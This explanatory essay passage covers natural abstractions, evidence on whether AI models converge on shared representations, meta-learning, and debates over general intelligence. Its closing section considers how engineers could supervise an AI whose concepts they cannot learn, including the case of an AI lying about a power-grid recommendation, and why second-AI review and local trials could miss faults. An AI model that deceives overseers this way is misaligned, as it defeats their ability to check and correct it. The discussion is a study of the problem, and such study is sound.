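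*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traces part of this failure to how Vafa and colleagues presented the data. They had represented each coordinate as one of 7,000 separate symbols, so the network had to learn from scratch which positions were close together. Liu and colleagues used ordinary numbers instead and added noise during training. Their network learned to fit an ellipse to the orbit, as Johannes Kepler did, when it was given a long record of positions, but it learned to represent forces internally, as in Newton's theory, when it was given only the most recent ones.

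People took most of a century to get from ellipses to forces, though both are excellent abstractions. This is compatible with the theorem, since different ways of dividing up the observations can have different natural latents. For example, two long stretches of an orbit share its shape, while position and velocity connect one moment to the next. So accurate prediction may lead a network towards abstractions people can recognise, but its memory and inputs help determine which ones it finds.

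### Are AI models becoming more alike?

In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, which is that neural networks converge on a shared statistical model of reality as they improve, whether they learn from text, images or something else. To test this, they used 1,024 pairs of pictures and captions. For each pair, they listed the ten most similar pictures according to a vision model and the ten most similar captions according to a language model, then calculated how much the lists overlapped. The overlap was greater for better language models.

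*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) found that this agreement is quite coarse. With the original pictures, one pair of models agreed on 13.5% of neighbours, compared with about 1% by chance. When the researchers searched 15 million pictures and captions, agreement fell to 0.8%. That is still far above chance for a pool that large, but pairs of vision models and pairs of language models kept much more of their agreement. For a picture of a car, a vision model's nearest neighbour might be another car in the same pose, while a language model's might be a caption about the same make of car.

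When Koepke and colleagues compared the nearest 1% of items instead of the nearest ten, agreement stayed about the same however many pictures they used. Text and image models therefore seem to share broad categories but arrange the members of each category differently. This is a serious problem for the idea that models are converging on one complete representation of reality, but much less of a problem for natural abstractions, because two people can share the concept CAR without agreeing on which two cars are most alike.

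The trend may also be levelling off. Koepke and colleagues tested 55 language models and found that recent ones did not become more like vision models as they scored higher on reasoning and knowledge tests. The trend partly continued when the researchers measured ability by how well models predict text or answer commonsense questions.

Some earlier evidence of convergence came from flawed measurements. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that wide networks can look similar even when their representations are unrelated. Deep networks can too, because researchers often compare every layer of one with every layer of the other and report the best match, which for networks with 30 and 40 layers is the best of 1,200. Gröger and colleagues corrected for both problems by shuffling the data so that captions no longer matched pictures, and measuring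 how much similarity remained. After the correction, most of the convergence in overall layout disappeared, but the networks still tended to place the same items near each other. Koepke and colleagues reply that ten neighbours out of about a thousand are still the nearest 1%, so this is the same coarse agreement.

Similar representations don't guarantee similar reasoning either. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports that language models are more alike in how they represent their inputs than in how they get from those inputs to an answer. Untrained models were even more alike than trained ones, scoring 0.864 against 0.612 on a common measure of similarity, so much of the resemblance may come from their shared design. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) suggests that future tests examine how systems use their representations in tasks. That seems right, because an AI could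 group things as people do and still draw different conclusions about them.

*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) nevertheless calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming, though it says there is no consensus on what models are converging towards.

### Shared data, senses and goals

AI models may simply be converging on human habits. Most large models learn from text that people wrote and photographs that people chose to take. If two models have a concept of weddings, they could have got it from people. *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* (2026) finds similar structure in many models, but says that separating the effects of shared data from those of a shared world remains an open question.

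The best reply comes from models of molecules, materials and proteins. *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared 59 of these models. Some take chemical formulas as text, and others use the three-dimensional positions of atoms. Models that were better at predicting the energy of materials had representations more like those of the best model. This is hard to explain by what people like to photograph or write about.

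But people still chose which molecules to include, and the models' representations depended more on their training data than on their architecture. When Edamadaka and colleagues tested structures very different from those in training, nearly all the models produced similar representations that contained little information. Evidently, models' representations can also be similar because they all lack the same information.

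Minds with different senses or goals could also form different abstractions. The theorem about natural latents applies only to things that both agents observe and predict in the same way, so it doesn't cover smells that only one of them can detect. Goals could matter too, since a system that sorts mushrooms by colour may never learn which ones are poisonous. *To Align or Not To Align* (2026) notes that models with different training objectives may preserve different notions of similarity even when their inputs are the same. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) similarly finds that the training procedure and objective determine which kinds of agreement between models are reliable.

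This matters less for a system with many tasks, because it has to learn many distinctions. Instruments can provide senses it lacks, as they did when people discovered radio waves. An AI that deals with people also has good reason to learn human concepts that aren't natural in any deeper sense. To predict what a cook will put in a salad, it helps to know that cooks treat tomatoes as vegetables. This reply is convincing for general systems that work with people, but much less so for a system that only studies proteins.

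### How a network can learn to learn

Training can give a machine the ability to learn abstractions from a few examples, which a world full of natural abstractions doesn't guarantee by itself. If "dax" always means red, a network can store that meaning in its parameters. If the word means something different in every exercise, and each exercise comes with a few examples, storing one meaning is useless, so training favours parameters that let the network infer the meaning from the examples. Researchers call this meta-learning, or learning to learn.

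In 2023, Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni trained a network on many small exercises with made-up words, some of which stood for coloured circles and others for operations such as repeating something three times. The network learned to interpret new combinations of words about as well as people, and made some of the same mistakes. But it had learned a good prior for one family of problems, and it failed on longer sequences and sentence structures that it hadn't practised.

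Kazuki Irie and Lake have since argued that language models get similar practice from ordinary training. To predict the next word in a document, a model often has to use names, rules or definitions that appeared earlier in that document. Enough varied practice of this kind could produce the in-context learning that models use on unfamiliar games.

Designers can also build useful assumptions into a network. *The Relational Bottleneck as an Inductive Bias for Efficient Abstraction* (Webb, Frankland and colleagues, 2023) describes networks whose reasoning part receives only relations between objects. Suppose the input is a dog, a cat and the same dog again. The reasoning part receives three facts: the first and second objects differ, the first and third are the same, and the second and third differ. A plane, a car and the same plane produce the same facts, so anything the network learns from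 the animals also applies to the vehicles.

One of these networks can learn relational patterns from as few as four examples, while standard networks need thousands. Webb and colleagues say that young children usually need fewer than 20. The network also did well on new objects after training on only five of the 100 possible objects. But it learns this quickly because it discards what the objects look like. A network with only this kind of input could never learn to recognise snow, so a general learner would also need other ways to learn.

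Critics can accept all this and still doubt that in-context learning is real concept learning. *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment*, a 2023 essay, argues that language models adapt only in ways that training has prepared. For example, a model told that "vulpnftj" equals −1 can add 3 to it, but only by putting the new name into a method it already has for variables. The essay says a model could learn a new game in much the same way, if the game was similar enough to others it knew.

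The essay cites as evidence that language models had produced no scientific breakthroughs. That is no longer true, since AI systems have helped settle several famous mathematical problems. The writer could still argue that these results only combined existing concepts, but people also form many new concepts by combining existing ones.

A more serious problem is that models lose what they learn in context unless someone saves it, which limits how far today's systems can build on their own discoveries. More advanced systems may not have this limit, since developers might find a better way to store what they learn.

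### A threshold or a collection of skills?

Some researchers expect general intelligence to appear in AI suddenly. *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment* argues that a system either has it or doesn't, just as a computer is either universal or not. On this view, the crucial ability is forming a new concept and immediately planning with it. If you forgot everything about tic-tac-toe and someone explained the rules, you could work out that the centre square is a good move before playing a game. According to the essay, other animals can't do this, because they learn what to do with a new thing only through experience with it.

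One commenter replied that the threshold for universality is extremely low. Rule 110, the row of black and white squares, already meets it, and computers crossed it decades ago without becoming intelligent. The commenter thinks people pulled ahead of other animals because language and culture let them accumulate ideas. The essay's writer answered that if people lacked a general ability, we should expect to find parts of nature they can't understand at all. The commenter pointed out that much of nature did seem incomprehensible at first, and that people came to understand it gradually.

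A related dispute is about whether general intelligence is one ability or many. *Is General Intelligence “Compact”?* contrasts a single procedure that works in most domains with an ensemble of narrow ones. A single ability could still improve gradually, so the two disputes aren't the same, but people who expect a threshold usually have a single ability in mind. The two sides make different predictions:

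| | A general ability with a threshold | A growing ensemble of skills |
|---|---|---|
| Progress | A sharp jump once the general ability takes over | Steadier gains as skills accumulate |
| Improvement in one domain | Helps in most other domains | Helps little in other domains |
| Safety methods developed for earlier systems | Likely to fail after the jump | More likely to keep working, with adjustments |

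The evidence from people is mixed. Training one skill hardly improves unrelated ones, as the ensemble view predicts, yet people who learn quickly in one job tend to learn quickly in many others. *Is General Intelligence “Compact”?* supports the ensemble view with the finding that babies can tell monkey faces apart at six months but mostly lose this skill by nine months. This is weak evidence, because a general learner would also get better at distinguishing the faces it sees every day.

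Scores can jump even when the underlying ability improves steadily, so the rapid rise in ARC-AGI-3 scores during 2026 may not reflect a threshold. If a task requires getting ten steps right, someone who gets each step right 80% of the time will finish it only 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.11). At 95% per step, they will finish it 60% of the time, and at 99%, 90%. Better harnesses also explain part of the rise.

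The two views may be closer than they seem. The ensemble essay allows for a system that creates a new narrow skill for each new kind of problem, much as DreamCoder builds a library for each domain. Someone who believes in a threshold could call the process that creates those skills general intelligence. The two sides would still disagree about whether that process appears suddenly and how well it works on problems unlike anything in training.

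### Could people understand what the AI understands?

An AI might be able to learn every human concept even if people couldn't learn all of its concepts. Wentworth and Lorell's theorem allows for this because it guarantees translation in only one direction. Suppose people describe a gas by its temperature, and an AI tracks every molecule in one part of it. The AI can calculate the temperature from the molecules, but people can't calculate the molecules' positions from the temperature. If both used natural latents for the same observations, they could translate in both directions, but an AI with plenty of memory might not use them because it doesn't need the smallest summary.

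There are fairly strong reasons to expect AI to learn human concepts. People have written about most of their concepts at length, and AI systems that work with people need those concepts to predict what people will do. There is much less evidence that people could learn all of an AI's concepts. People can relate only about four variables at once, and the researchers who taught AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters first removed the ideas that seemed too hard to teach.

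*A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment* claims, much as David Deutsch does, that people can in principle understand anything. But an explanation won't help someone decide whether to follow an AI's advice if it is too long to read before they have to decide.

If AI can learn human concepts but people can't learn all of its concepts, people could at least tell it what they want in ordinary words, and it would know what they meant. One alignment plan that builds on *Natural Abstractions* is to find the parts of an AI that represent its goals and replace them with what its users value, expressed in abstractions the AI already has. People would need to find the right human concepts inside the AI, but they wouldn't need to understand the rest of it. However, an AI could know what people want without wanting to provide it, so its understanding would not be enough to make it safe.

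Supervising the AI would be harder. Suppose it recommends a change to a power grid, and its reasons involve a concept that no engineer can learn. The engineers could ask whether the change might cause blackouts, and the AI could answer in terms they understand. But the answer, like the temperature of a gas, might be accurate and still leave out nearly all the detail. If the engineers suspected that the AI was mistaken or lying, they couldn't check its reasoning step by step.

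Engineers could still check some things without understanding them. A computer can confirm that a proof is correct, for example, even if nobody has read all of it. No program can do the same for a power grid, because someone first has to state exactly what would make the grid safe, including in situations the engineers haven't thought of. They could ask a second AI to review the first AI's plan for changing the grid, but it might share the first one's mistakes. They could also try the change in one town first, but that would miss a fault that appears only when the whole country is connected.
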